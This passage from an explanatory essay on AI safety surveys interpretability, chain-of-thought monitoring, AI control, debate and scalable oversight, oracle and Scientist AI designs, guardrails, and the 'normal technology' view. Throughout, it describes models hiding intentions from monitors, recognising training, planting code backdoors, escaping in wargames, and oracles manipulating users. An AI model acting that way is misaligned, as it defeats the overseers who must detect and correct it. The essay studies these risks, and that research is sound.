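*Interpretability* is the study of what happens inside a neural network. Amodei values it because it could show what a model would do in situations that nobody can test directly. In his view, developers can use it alongside training by looking inside a trained model for problems, adjusting the training and looking again.

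The method is still far from that goal. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Rohin Shah and Sebastian Farquhar of Google DeepMind describe how their team moved most of its effort away from sparse autoencoders, which try to split a network's activity into many simpler parts that a person can recognise. The team had concentrated on these but got mostly negative results when it tried to use them on practical tasks. It had more success with probes, which are small programs that read a model's internal activity and flag one particular thing, such as a dangerous request. Google now uses probes in its products to help prevent misuse. A probe can find only what its designers knew to look for, so it falls far short of a full account of a model's goals.

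Developers can also read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Pachocki calls monitoring this reasoning OpenAI's main bet for checking whether alignment has worked. The company rewards the result but tries not to reward or penalise the reasoning itself, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in it. Shah and Farquhar add that a model cannot solve a really hard problem without writing out its reasoning, so a dangerous plan that required much thought should leave traces in the text.

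Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers do have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing anything down. Shah is more hopeful. He told Robert Wiblin in an interview that he expects the method to last longer than most people think.

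In case all this fails, Google DeepMind has a second line of defence, which relies on control rather than alignment and assumes the model is misaligned. Shah and colleagues treat the model as a company would treat an employee who might be a spy, restricting what it can access and monitoring what it does. They warn against using the monitor's findings to train the model, because it might learn to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up.

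### How a weaker judge can assess a stronger system

All these methods need someone to decide whether the model has done well. When an AI writes 100,000 lines of code, nobody has time to read them, and a superintelligence might write code that nobody could understand. *Scalable oversight* is the attempt to let people or weaker AIs supervise systems more capable than themselves.

One approach, *iterated amplification*, gives a person a team of AI helpers. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a simple form of it, in which a person answers questions with access to a model. To judge whether a bridge design is safe, for example, the person could have the model check the steel, the foundations and the wind load separately, then combine the answers. Developers then train a new model to give the same answers as the person and helpers working together. The person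 uses the new model to answer harder questions, and the process repeats. Each model learns from a team that is more capable than the person alone, but if the team gets one part of a question wrong, the next model can learn the mistake.

In *debate*, two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. For example, a judge who cannot review a whole program can still check a claim that line 412 deletes customers' records. Proponents hope that lies are easier to expose than to defend.

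A dishonest debater can try to win by splitting an easy question into many hard ones, so that its opponent cannot tell which part contains the error. Shah and Farquhar describe a version of debate that partly addresses this. The opponent estimates how likely each part is to be true, and the dishonest debater must then say which estimate is wrong, which it cannot do because it has made the parts too confusing.

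Carro, Mester and colleagues tested debate on 507 people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, then read a debate between two copies of an AI model and chose again. About half of them began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer, which might be the wrong one, accuracy did not improve.

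Random guessing would score 50%, so 57.6% is a modest result, but it shows that debate can correct mistaken beliefs. Groups of people did better, reaching 65.3% with weighted voting. The results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. These mixed results are a problem for the stepwise plan because people cannot judge millions of outputs, so AI judges would have to do most of the judging.

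*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps AI judges. One AI solved a coding or logic problem, another criticised the solution, and a weaker AI decided whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models, where judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than when the solver argued alone. For the critic to help, it had to be better than the judge at recognising correct answers, and the judge had to check the criticism rather than just believe it. One independent criticism gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added almost nothing.

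Debate's adversarial format may not suit the weakest judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AIs worked through their disagreement together instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this helped the weakest judges by 6.3% on average but made stronger judges slightly worse.

Debate may be more useful in training than in one-off decisions. A model that trains on an AI judge's scores often learns to exploit the judge's weaknesses, so its scores rise while its answers get worse. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that training models to debate each other prevented this decline, although accuracy eventually stopped improving. These results come mostly from tasks whose answers researchers can check, but the stepwise plan most needs debate for tasks where they can't.

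### How oversight fares as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to measure how quickly oversight weakens in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025). They had language models play four games, each between an overseer, or "Guard", and an adversary, or "Houdini". They used the results to give each model one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, on the Elo scale that chess players use. If a Guard has rating *G* and a Houdini has rating *H*, the Guard's chance of winning is

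1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

If the two sides have equal ratings, each has a 50% chance of winning. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard's chance falls to about 9%.

They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as rated on a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. They fitted lines to the data to estimate how well a Guard could oversee a Houdini with a general rating 400 points higher.

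| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers identify a secret killer among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the true side of an argument | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer finds a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate had the highest success rate, at 51.7%, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time, so this is close to no oversight. Success generally fell further as the gap widened.

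As models became more capable, overseers improved faster than adversaries in the games Mafia, Debate and Wargames. In Backdoor Code, adversaries improved faster, but mainly because more capable models wrote more programs that worked. Among hidden flaws that worked, those from more capable models were no more likely to escape the reviewer.

The four percentages are a poor guide to the chance of losing control of a real system. They depend heavily on the rules, so a Mafia game with more villagers or more killers might give quite different results, and the models were only playing parts that researchers had assigned them. The general decline is more informative, and it supports Aguirre's concern about overseers who are far less capable than what they oversee.

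Engels and colleagues also examined the kind of chain that Aguirre doubts, in which each trusted AI oversees a slightly stronger one. In some cases they calculated, intermediate stages raised the chance of success from about 5% to about 95%. But when the game favoured the adversary, a single stage worked best. The estimates in the table already use the best number of stages for each game, so they show that a chain does not always make up for weak oversight.

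### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose each generation of AI has a 95% chance of passing on the intended goals to the next. The chance that ten generations in a row all do so is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and after 14 generations it is below half. For a 95% chance over ten generations, each would need to succeed about 99.5% of the time. This calculation is a more precise version of Aguirre's story of the fern and General Motors.

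The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody ever repairs them. Neither is likely to be exactly true.

If errors are not independent, the result could be better or worse. If one training method either works for every generation or fails for every generation, the chance that all ten succeed could be as high as 95%, because there is only one risk instead of ten. But shared errors also make failures harder to catch. If three monitors each miss 10% of bad actions and their errors are independent, all three will miss the same action only 0.1% of the time. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spots, they could all miss it 10% of the time.

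OpenAI's strategy of stacking several defences, so that all would have to fail at once, relies on the defences having different weaknesses. Some evidence suggests that variety helps. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reports an experiment in which three different monitors beat three copies of one monitor by a factor of 2.4, using the same computing power. But Amodei himself warns that companies train their systems in similar ways, so many could fail together. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) adds that AI checks will become much cheaper than human ones. Companies may then deploy more AI because it has passed more checks, even though the AI doing the checking makes the same errors.

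Repairing faults can change the figures much more. Suppose a generation with the right goals still passes them on 95% of the time, but developers sometimes find an inherited fault and correct it in the next generation.

| Chance of correcting an inherited fault | Chance that the tenth generation has the intended goals |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 10% | 73% |
| 50% | 91% |
| 90% | 95% |

So developers do not need a perfect chain if they are reasonably good at finding faults. However, there is still a 40% chance that at least one of the ten generations has the wrong goals for a while. Repair helps only if that generation neither does irreversible damage nor prevents people from correcting it, which is much more plausible for a coding assistant than for a superintelligence.

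Developers do fix current systems after they fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported that a model built for long tasks had failed while staff were using it, in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. The company paused access, designed new tests, improved the model's training and monitoring, and restored limited access.

Step-by-step control may be harder when AI does most of the work. In *SAHOO* (2026), a system improved its own answers for up to 20 rounds under safeguards meant to limit drift. It broke none of its constraints on 63 coding tasks and 63 mathematics tasks, but broke them 170 times on 63 tasks that tested truthfulness. Errors in code and arithmetic are relatively easy to check. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that developers may reinforce an AI judge's blind spots if they update it using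 outputs it approved earlier. A fault could then become harder to find with each round.

### Whether the methods will work on stronger systems

Critics object that success with weaker systems may provide little evidence about stronger ones. Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's constitution the best approach currently available but doubts it could ultimately work on its own. Shah and colleagues limit their plan to AI that matches roughly the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. They leave new risks from superintelligence to later research.

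The usual reply is that a method only has to work on the next generation of AI, not on a superintelligence straight away, because that generation can then help people prepare for the one after. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) set the goal of building an AI aligned well enough to help solve the remaining alignment problems. Shah and Farquhar think progress on aligning today's models will probably carry over to the first models that greatly speed up AI research, since the two are likely to be similar enough. OpenAI believes greater intelligence can help align superintelligence, but says nobody has proved this yet.

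On this view, the dangerous transition is from the last AI that could not overpower people to the first that could, and the two might differ only slightly in ability. But behaviour could still change suddenly even if ability grows gradually, because an AI with the wrong goals may behave well until people can no longer correct it. Examining its internal workings might expose such an AI when tests of behaviour would not, so the stepwise view depends heavily on the science of interpreting those workings, which is still immature.

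Harlan Stewart, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks companies contradict themselves when they predict superhuman AI within a few years yet suggest that this leaves enough time for trial and error. He also thinks developers should have to show that their projects are safe, instead of asking critics to prove them dangerous.

Some developers now partly agree that safety work needs more time. Amodei wants the industry to slow down but not stop. Pachocki writes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Their case for step-by-step control therefore requires companies to wait when their safety methods fall behind, even if their competitors keep going.

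Building control step by step also requires people to stay involved. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes a "misalignment cycle", in which misaligned AI agents build more capable successors that inherit their faults. Staff at frontier AI companies review only a small share of what the agents do, usually after other agents have checked it. Reviewers who cannot keep up must either approve work they have not understood or hand still more of the reviewing to agents.

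More than 100 researchers and officials, including people from leading AI companies, met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for safety research. They divided the work into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, controlling systems after release, and making society more resilient. They made resilience a separate area that year because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. For loss of control, their priorities included tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and ways to keep its written reasoning honest and readable. They also wanted methods for verifying that AI systems that supervise other AI systems are trustworthy. Companies already rely on such supervisors, but researchers do not yet know how to check them.

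## The proposal to build AI that only answers questions

If the danger comes from AI that acts, developers could instead build AI that only answers questions. It could not move money, run a laboratory or copy itself onto another computer. People would read its answers and decide what to do. It might still find a new drug or a flaw in a bridge design, so its owners would get much of what they want from a very capable AI.

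Researchers have worked out this idea in four main designs.

| Design | What it computes | What it learns from | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle (2012) | An answer to a question | Left open | Affect the world except through its answers |
| Tool (2012) | The options that do best on a measure the user chooses, with reasons | Left open | Carry out any of the options |
| Services (2019) | One limited result, such as a translation or a circuit layout | Data and feedback for that one task | Pursue aims beyond the task or exceed its budget |
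| Scientist AI (2025) | The probability that a statement is true | Measurements, proofs and program outputs, plus records of who said what | Learn from the effects of its own answers, or remember earlier questions |

The two designs from 2012 leave training open because they predate today's language models.

### Oracles, tools and services

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked whether people could safely use a superintelligence that might have bad goals if they let it do nothing except answer questions. They considered both confining such an oracle and shaping its motives, and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. An oracle's answers change what readers do next. For example, an oracle that had some use for more computing power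 could slant its advice on where to build data centres.

In the same year Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised MIRI (then called the Singularity Institute) for overlooking the safer possibility of AI that works as a tool. His example in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* was Google Maps, which finds and displays a good route but does not drive the car. Such a tool calculates which action would do best on some measure, then explains the result and the alternatives to its user. Armstrong and his colleagues were designing ways to confine an AI that might want to escape, but Karnofsky thought a tool would not need confining because, like route-finding software, it would have no stake in whether the user followed its advice.

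The engineer Eric Drexler, also at Oxford, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI could do everything people want without any single system doing all of it. A city planning a hospital might use one service to translate building codes, another to calculate loads and a third to draw floor plans, with people choosing among the results. Each service has one task, a budget and a deadline. Other services build new ones as needed, so AI as a whole could improve quickly without any system improving itself.

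Drexler's design permits some action, since a delivery service has to drive a van, but it limits the scope of any one system's aims. However, if one service sets targets, another makes plans and several more carry them out, the combination may behave like an agent even though none of its parts does. Drexler expects people to make the top-level choices themselves, but they could hand those to a service too.

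### How Bengio's Scientist AI would work

Yoshua Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build an AI that understands the world but has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI threatens human control only if it combines intelligence, goals and the ability to act. Removing one of these would avert most of the risk, but each is a matter of degree, so the proposed design restricts two. The AI would keep its intelligence, but it is meant to have no goals, and it could act only by reporting a probability. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) models the design on scientific theories, because a theory describes how the world is, not how it ought to be.

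The core of the design is a program called the Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user enters "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the Predictor returns 0.05. A language model also computes probabilities, but of which word comes next, so it can assign a high probability to a popular falsehood.

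LawZero therefore plans to enter measurements, proofs and program outputs into the training data as facts, and everything else as a record that somebody said something. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Flat Earth Society page stating that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards. The data would record only that the society stated this in 2025. Whether the claim is true is a hidden variable, and the Predictor has to work out its probability from all the other evidence.

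The sorting is also meant to keep the system from adopting human motives. Human writing contains many threats, flattery and pleas for survival, and a system that learns to continue such text may pick up the drives behind it. The Predictor instead has to explain why somebody wrote a threat, which doesn't require it to make one. Bengio and his colleagues assume that it will learn to tell "this is true" from "somebody wrote this" even in subjects where the data contain few established facts, but they say experiments still have to confirm this.

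The design uses Bayesian reasoning to turn evidence into probabilities, weighing every plausible theory by how well it fits the data and how simple it is. Suppose two equally simple theories fit the data on a new drug equally well, but one gives a 40% chance of liver damage and the other gives none. The Predictor should average the two and report 20%, whereas a model trained in the ordinary way can settle on one theory and report 0%. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its starting weight. Bengio and colleagues expect this to count against theories with hidden agendas, since ten extra bits of instructions would make such a theory's starting weight 1,024 times smaller. Nobody can average over all possible theories exactly, so a neural network would approximate the average, and more computing power should make the approximation more accurate.

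LawZero also rules out rewarding the Predictor for anything that happens because of its answers, a condition it calls consequence invariance. To show why, LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to predict the World Cup. He can make sure he is right by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. The Predictor trains on a fixed set of data, so no version of it is rewarded for changing a result. It also keeps no memory of earlier questions.

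### Scoring answers that nobody reads

In *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke had earlier proposed another way to remove the incentive to influence people, called the *counterfactual oracle*. Suppose a trader wants to know the price of copper a month from now.

1. The oracle writes down a forecast.
2. In one case out of 100, a random device that the oracle cannot influence erases the forecast before anyone sees it.
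3. If the device erased the forecast, a program waits a month, compares it with the real price and scores the oracle.
4. If the device did not erase it, the trader reads the forecast and the oracle scores zero, whatever happens.

The oracle's expected score is therefore

0.01 × (its score when nobody reads the answer) + 0.99 × 0.

The oracle cannot raise its score by wording its forecast so that traders push copper towards the predicted price, because it scores zero whenever traders read the forecast. Its best policy is to give the forecast that would be most accurate if nobody saw it. The figure of one in 100 does not affect which answer is best, but it limits how much the oracle can learn, since 10,000 questions produce only about 100 scores.

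The scheme requires an oracle that cares only about its score on the present question. An oracle that also cared about future scores could use one of the answers people read to get the rules changed. So developers must still be able to give an AI the goal they intend, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt they can.

Even a counterfactual oracle that worked perfectly could not serve some questions:

- **Plans that somebody has to try.** Nobody can score an answer to "How should we end this drought?" without carrying out the plan, and then the answer has influenced the world after all.
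- **The effects of the answer itself.** The oracle could forecast whether a dam will burst if nobody gets a warning, which is useful. It could not forecast how many people would leave if they read that warning.
- **Questions that take too long to settle.** A forecast of the sea level in 2100 produces no score for decades.
- **Emergencies.** People may be unable to do without the one answer in 100 that the device erases.

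Bengio and colleagues would ask the Predictor to imagine the erasure. A user can put it in the question: how likely is this event if somebody deletes the answer at once? But an assumption that contradicts the Predictor's data creates a mathematical problem. The probability of *Y* given *X* is

P(*Y* given *X*) = P(*X* and *Y*) / P(*X*).

If *X* is impossible, this conditional probability is 0/0, and no answer is more correct than another. A hidden agent inside the system could then give whichever answer served its goals. Under the proposal, the system would therefore refuse questions with impossible premises, and also questions with very improbable premises if harm could result.

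### Forecasts that make themselves true

Some forecasts change the event they are about. Suppose depositors act on an oracle's forecasts of whether their bank will fail. If the oracle publishes a chance of failure below 50%, they leave their money in the bank, and it has a 5% chance of failing. If the oracle publishes 50% or more, they rush to withdraw, and the chance becomes 95%.

| Published forecast | Chance of failure after publication | Error |
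|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | none |
| 30% | 5% | 25 points |
| 70% | 95% | 25 points |
| 95% | 95% | none |

The 5% and 95% forecasts are both exactly right, so an oracle that chose forecasts only for their accuracy would have no reason to choose the one that saves the bank over the other.

With slightly different numbers, the oracle would do better by publishing the other forecast. A common penalty for forecasts is the squared error, and a forecaster who correctly gives a probability *p* can expect a penalty of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.0475 for both 5% and 95%. But if a rush to withdraw made failure 99% certain, the expected penalty for publishing 99% would be 0.0099, about a fifth as much. An oracle that minimised its penalties on published forecasts would therefore do best by ruining the bank, even without ill will, because the outcome would be easier to predict.

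A counterfactual oracle would have no such incentive, but its forecast could be wrong as soon as people read it. If the bank's chance of failing without any forecast were 60%, the oracle would predict 60%, and publishing that forecast would raise the chance to 95%.

For Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues propose that the Predictor estimate the effects of publishing a forecast, as it would for any other event. It estimates what would happen if the system published a forecast of 5% and what would happen if it published 95%. Separate code, which people can read and audit, then chooses between the forecasts that would be accurate if published, based on safety.

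Sometimes no forecast is accurate. Suppose the government would rescue the bank if the published forecast were 50% or higher, which would cut the risk to 5%, but a lower forecast would leave the risk at 95%. Every possible forecast would then be off by at least 45 percentage points, and the code would output one with the smallest error it could find.

This moves the choice from the Predictor to whoever writes the code. For a bank, nearly everyone would choose the 5% forecast. For a close election, choosing the forecast could mean choosing the winner, which would be unacceptable even if the code could be audited. Bengio and colleagues suggest withholding such answers. But if a system regularly published low risks for banks and withheld high ones, depositors would soon learn that a missing forecast meant high risk, and would withdraw their money.

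### Advice that nobody can check

Yudkowsky answered Karnofsky the following month in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He argued that Google Maps is a poor model for more powerful tools, because drivers know what makes a route good and can see whether they have one. A tool that had to plan a cure for cancer would search through a vast number of plans and predict the consequences of each. It could show its user only a few of those consequences. Choosing the ones that matter would require knowing what people care about, which is a large part of the alignment problem. A plan might also rank highest because of a side effect that the tool did not show the user.

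Karnofsky's tool still has the advantage that a wrong answer on a screen does less harm than a wrong action in the world, and the user can ask questions, demand alternatives or refuse. How much this protects people depends on how hard the answer is to check. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 is right. Engineers can test a reactor design by building a prototype, but nobody can run a trial of a country's economic policy for the next 30 years.

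Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed a *low-bandwidth oracle* for cases where people fear the AI might manipulate them. The users write a short list of possible answers, and the oracle can only pick one. With eight options, each answer conveys at most three bits of information, far too little for a persuasive speech. But the information adds up over repeated questions, and ten of them allow about a billion different sequences of answers. The limit therefore protects people best when they ask rarely and the questions are unrelated.

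Users may also stop checking the oracle's advice. A manager who has followed its advice 100 times with good results has little reason to spend a day examining the next recommendation. If she carries out whatever it recommends, the two together make up an agent in which the oracle makes the decisions.

### Whether a predictor could have goals of its own

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Scientist AI would have the same kinds of alignment failure as agents. It also questions how an AI could predict the world without modelling itself. The 2026 version of the design partly addresses this second objection by having the Predictor reason about the system's own published answers, among other things.

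The worry about hidden goals is more serious. To predict people who make plans, a network may need a part that can plan. If that part developed its own goals, the Predictor could answer honestly almost all the time and lie on the few occasions that mattered. This could happen even though nobody had rewarded the Predictor for influencing anything.

Bengio and colleagues respond with a mathematical bound. They count a predictor as dangerous if, even behind its safety checks, it would make serious harm more likely than a chosen limit allows. They then group possible predictors by how closely each one matches the ideal probabilities, and show that

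chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any of these groups before training begins, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could multiply the share by at most 1,000, the chance would be no more than one in a million. If training could multiply it by a billion, the bound would be 1 and would provide no guarantee.

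They expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would require many false reports of safety that fit together. If a disaster required 20 such errors and each had an independent 1% chance, the odds against it would be 10⁴⁰ to one. But a hidden planner would make all 20 errors for the same reason, so they would not be independent. Bengio and his colleagues reply that predictors with such a planner would be rare, and that training would not favour them because it ignores consequences.

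This is plausible, but the bound assumes that *C* is not large, which they argue for but do not prove. Training does find extremely rare networks, since almost no random network predicts anything well. So it matters whether hidden aims tend to accompany the abilities that make a predictor accurate. The argument that they don't is stronger for predictors than for agents, because developers reward agents for getting results.

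LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) limits its safety case to whether the Predictor develops goals. The case does not cover one-off mistakes, people who misuse honest answers, or agents that developers build on top of the Predictor. An honest system can also miss a danger if its data contain no sign of that danger.

LawZero has not yet shown a working Scientist AI. Its 2026 paper lists what sorting the training data must achieve but does not give a finished method. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip maker Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and test the core components at scale. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, a favourable essay in a Canadian magazine, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first products in 2027.

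### Why tools turn into agents

Even if question-answerers are safer, companies may not stick to them. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will outperform tools for two reasons.

One problem with this proposal is that people are slow. If a job takes 200 steps and an AI needs one second for each, an agent finishes in a little over three minutes. If a person spends five minutes reading and carrying out each step that a tool recommends, the same job takes almost 17 hours. A bank that trades shares this way will lose to one that lets its software trade.

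Branwen's other reason is that acting makes an AI more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and which line of thought to pursue, while a tool can only use what it is given. Similarly, a doctor who can order tests will usually reach a better diagnosis than one who can only read the patient's file.

Bengio and colleagues dispute this for science. An AI can rank experiments by how much each would reduce uncertainty, and leave people to carry them out. If two theories are equally likely, an experiment that would give a different definite result under each provides one bit of information, while one that would give the same result under both provides none. The AI needs only probabilities to calculate this. Bengio and colleagues would still have to stop it from recommending experiments that tamper with the source of the information. Their method also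 doesn't solve the problem that people are slow.

Turning an AI that only answers questions into an agent would take very little engineering. Bengio and his colleagues point out that a user could repeatedly ask a Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach some goal, have other software carry out the answers, and feed the results into the next question. The Predictor would still only be estimating probabilities, but the system as a whole would be an agent.

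The market has moved towards agents, as Branwen expected. In 1994 the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni predicted that society would reject autonomous agents unless somebody found a credible way to make them safe. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that society has not rejected them. In March 2025 Aguirre wrote that major AI companies were putting vast resources into autonomy and had informally named 2025 the "year of the agent". Agent releases accelerated sharply that year, and the agents needed less and less supervision. By early 2026 the open-source agent OpenClaw and its derivatives had become the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. Doubts about reliability and security still hold some organisations back, but most of these are looking for safer agents rather than a return to tools.

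LawZero is also drawn toward building agents. It says its current research directions include agents built on the Predictor, though its design would keep any goals in separate code that people can inspect.

Aguirre would use the law to change the incentives. Companies that built the kind of autonomous, general AI he warns against would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for any harm it caused even if they had taken reasonable care. Developers of more limited systems would get some protection from lawsuits. An agent that saved a company 17 hours might then cost more to insure than it earned. The rule would be less effective against a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

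### Using a question-answerer to guard agents

A question-answerer can be useful alongside agents. LawZero's first planned product is a *guardrail*, which would examine the actions that other companies' agents propose and block those that are too risky. In the method Bengio and colleagues describe, the guardrail considers the plausible meanings of a safety rule, estimates the chance that an action would break the rule under at least one of them, and blocks the action if that chance is too high.

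Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent that must not endanger patients, and the agent proposes to cancel 200 follow-up appointments to shorten the waiting list. "Endanger" might mean only direct injury, or it might also include a late diagnosis. The agent's goal of shortening the list gives it a reason to choose the narrow meaning. The guardrail doesn't have that goal, so it can give weight to the wider meaning and block the cancellations.

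The Predictor's own answers would go through a similar check. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%. It then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to serious harm, so the system returns no prediction.

The check compares the odds of harm with and without the answer. If the risk in the toxin example were 0.1% without the answer, releasing the answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 430. A rule based on odds treats a rise from one in a million to one in 100,000 as much worse than a rise from 50% to 60%, because the first multiplies the odds by ten and the second by only 1.5. That suits rare catastrophes but works less well for everyday harms, because going from 50% to 60% adds far more expected damage if the harm is equally bad.

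The total risk also depends on how many actions an agent takes. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, each with a 0.1% chance of causing harm, and the guardrail blocks only actions with a risk above 1%. Every action passes, and about ten a day cause harm. The people who set the limit would have to lower it as agents took more actions, or have the guardrail assess whole plans as well as single steps.

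Until Scientist AI exists, Bengio and his colleagues would adapt ordinary language models to take its place. These models have learned from human writing and may have picked up human motives. They may also be able to detect when they are being trained. In an experiment that LawZero describes on its research page, Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed the internal activity of language models at one sentence of a text, then asked which sentence it was. The models often identified it with perfect accuracy. They could also learn to distinguish random noise from dropout, a disturbance that developers sometimes apply during training but not afterwards. A model that could recognise training might behave differently during it, though the experiment does not show that any model does.

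Bengio and his colleagues say that a guardrail must also be at least as capable as the agent it guards against, or the agent may find a way round it. LawZero therefore has to keep up with the largest AI companies, using a method nobody has yet tried at their scale. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to the work, which is less than Meta alone expects to spend every day in 2026.

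## The view that society can control AI as it controls other technologies

People control electricity, aircraft and medicines largely from the outside, with fuses, licences, inspectors, insurers and courts. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people can control AI in much the same way, without first settling what its goals are. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) uses "normal" to mean that AI will remain a tool, that its effects will take decades to unfold, and that existing institutions can adapt to it. A normal technology can still matter a great deal, since the essay counts even electricity and the internet as normal.

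Mark Zuckerberg has a different version of social control in mind, in which everyone has their own superintelligence. He thinks no single system, company or government will then be able to dominate the rest.

### Limits on power instead of intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. Like Grace, they think people get most of their power from tools, knowledge and institutions. An AI's abilities likewise have to become power before they can do much harm, and people can interfere with that step.

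Narayanan and Kapoor favour controlling AI through many overlapping measures. An AI bookkeeper that worked out how to empty its employer's accounts, for example, could not do so if its login only let it read invoices and every payment over 10,000 dollars needed two people's approval. The bank's software might also freeze an odd transfer, an auditor might spot a false entry, and backups would let the company restore altered files. If the theft succeeded anyway, the risk of a lawsuit would give the AI's maker a reason to do better. None of these measures requires anyone to know the AI's goals, which is an advantage when training can score only behaviour.

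The AI might persuade the two approvers to sign. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting events such as elections, where chance plays a large part. If they are wrong about persuasion, every safeguard that depends on human approval becomes weaker.

They also expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI. This work helps only if people have time to do it properly, and the slow executive in Aguirre's example did not. The AI bookkeeper is easy to restrain because its employer gave it so little authority, but employers will be tempted to give it more.

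### Why adoption takes longer than invention

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of a technology into three stages. In an example from Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, building a better language model is invention, using it to make a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting most law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Diffusion is usually the slowest stage. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to rebuild workshops laid out around a single steam engine.

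Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can cause serious harm. A widely used American program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it at a hospital. Results like that make hospitals cautious. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan stresses the large gap between models and products, since testing a model does not show whether a product built on it is useful.

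If this is right, regulators, insurers and courts would deal with AI's failures one industry at a time, as they did with cars. Society would never suddenly have to cope with superintelligence.

### What the progress of 2026 does to the argument

*AI is not normal technology* (2026), a critique on LessWrong, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay remains popular mainly because people, including the critic, would like it to be true. That may explain the essay's popularity, but it is not evidence that the essay is wrong. AI's very rapid improvement in 2026 does not contradict the essay either, because the essay says that the slow part comes after invention.

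The harder problem is that adoption is slowed much more in some fields than in others. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November without the clinical trials or staff retraining that a hospital might need first. AI companies also face few of these obstacles when they use their own models to do research, because the same firm invents the technology, makes the product and is its first customer. Their staff already review only a small share of what their agents do. If a hospital takes ten years to adopt an AI, that doesn't slow the company that is building the next one. Somebody could therefore build a system capable of overpowering society while society is still adapting to the systems of 2026.

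In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor respond to readers who had moved towards their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. They write that such readers may not have understood the thesis, and that if one product can change people's minds about the course of AI, the evidence behind their opinions was probably weak. The same reasoning applies to an impressive product, since a model can prove an astonishing theorem without changing much about how a bank or a court works.

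This is fair, but if neither weak nor strong models would count as evidence against the view, it needs some other test. The best one is probably how much authority organisations give to AI without close supervision. On that test, the evidence is less favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor. OpenClaw spread so fast largely because individuals could install it without asking a hospital board or a regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor's safeguards may still be the right ones in that case, but institutions would have to put them in place within months.

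### Why some people fear a superintelligence that obeys

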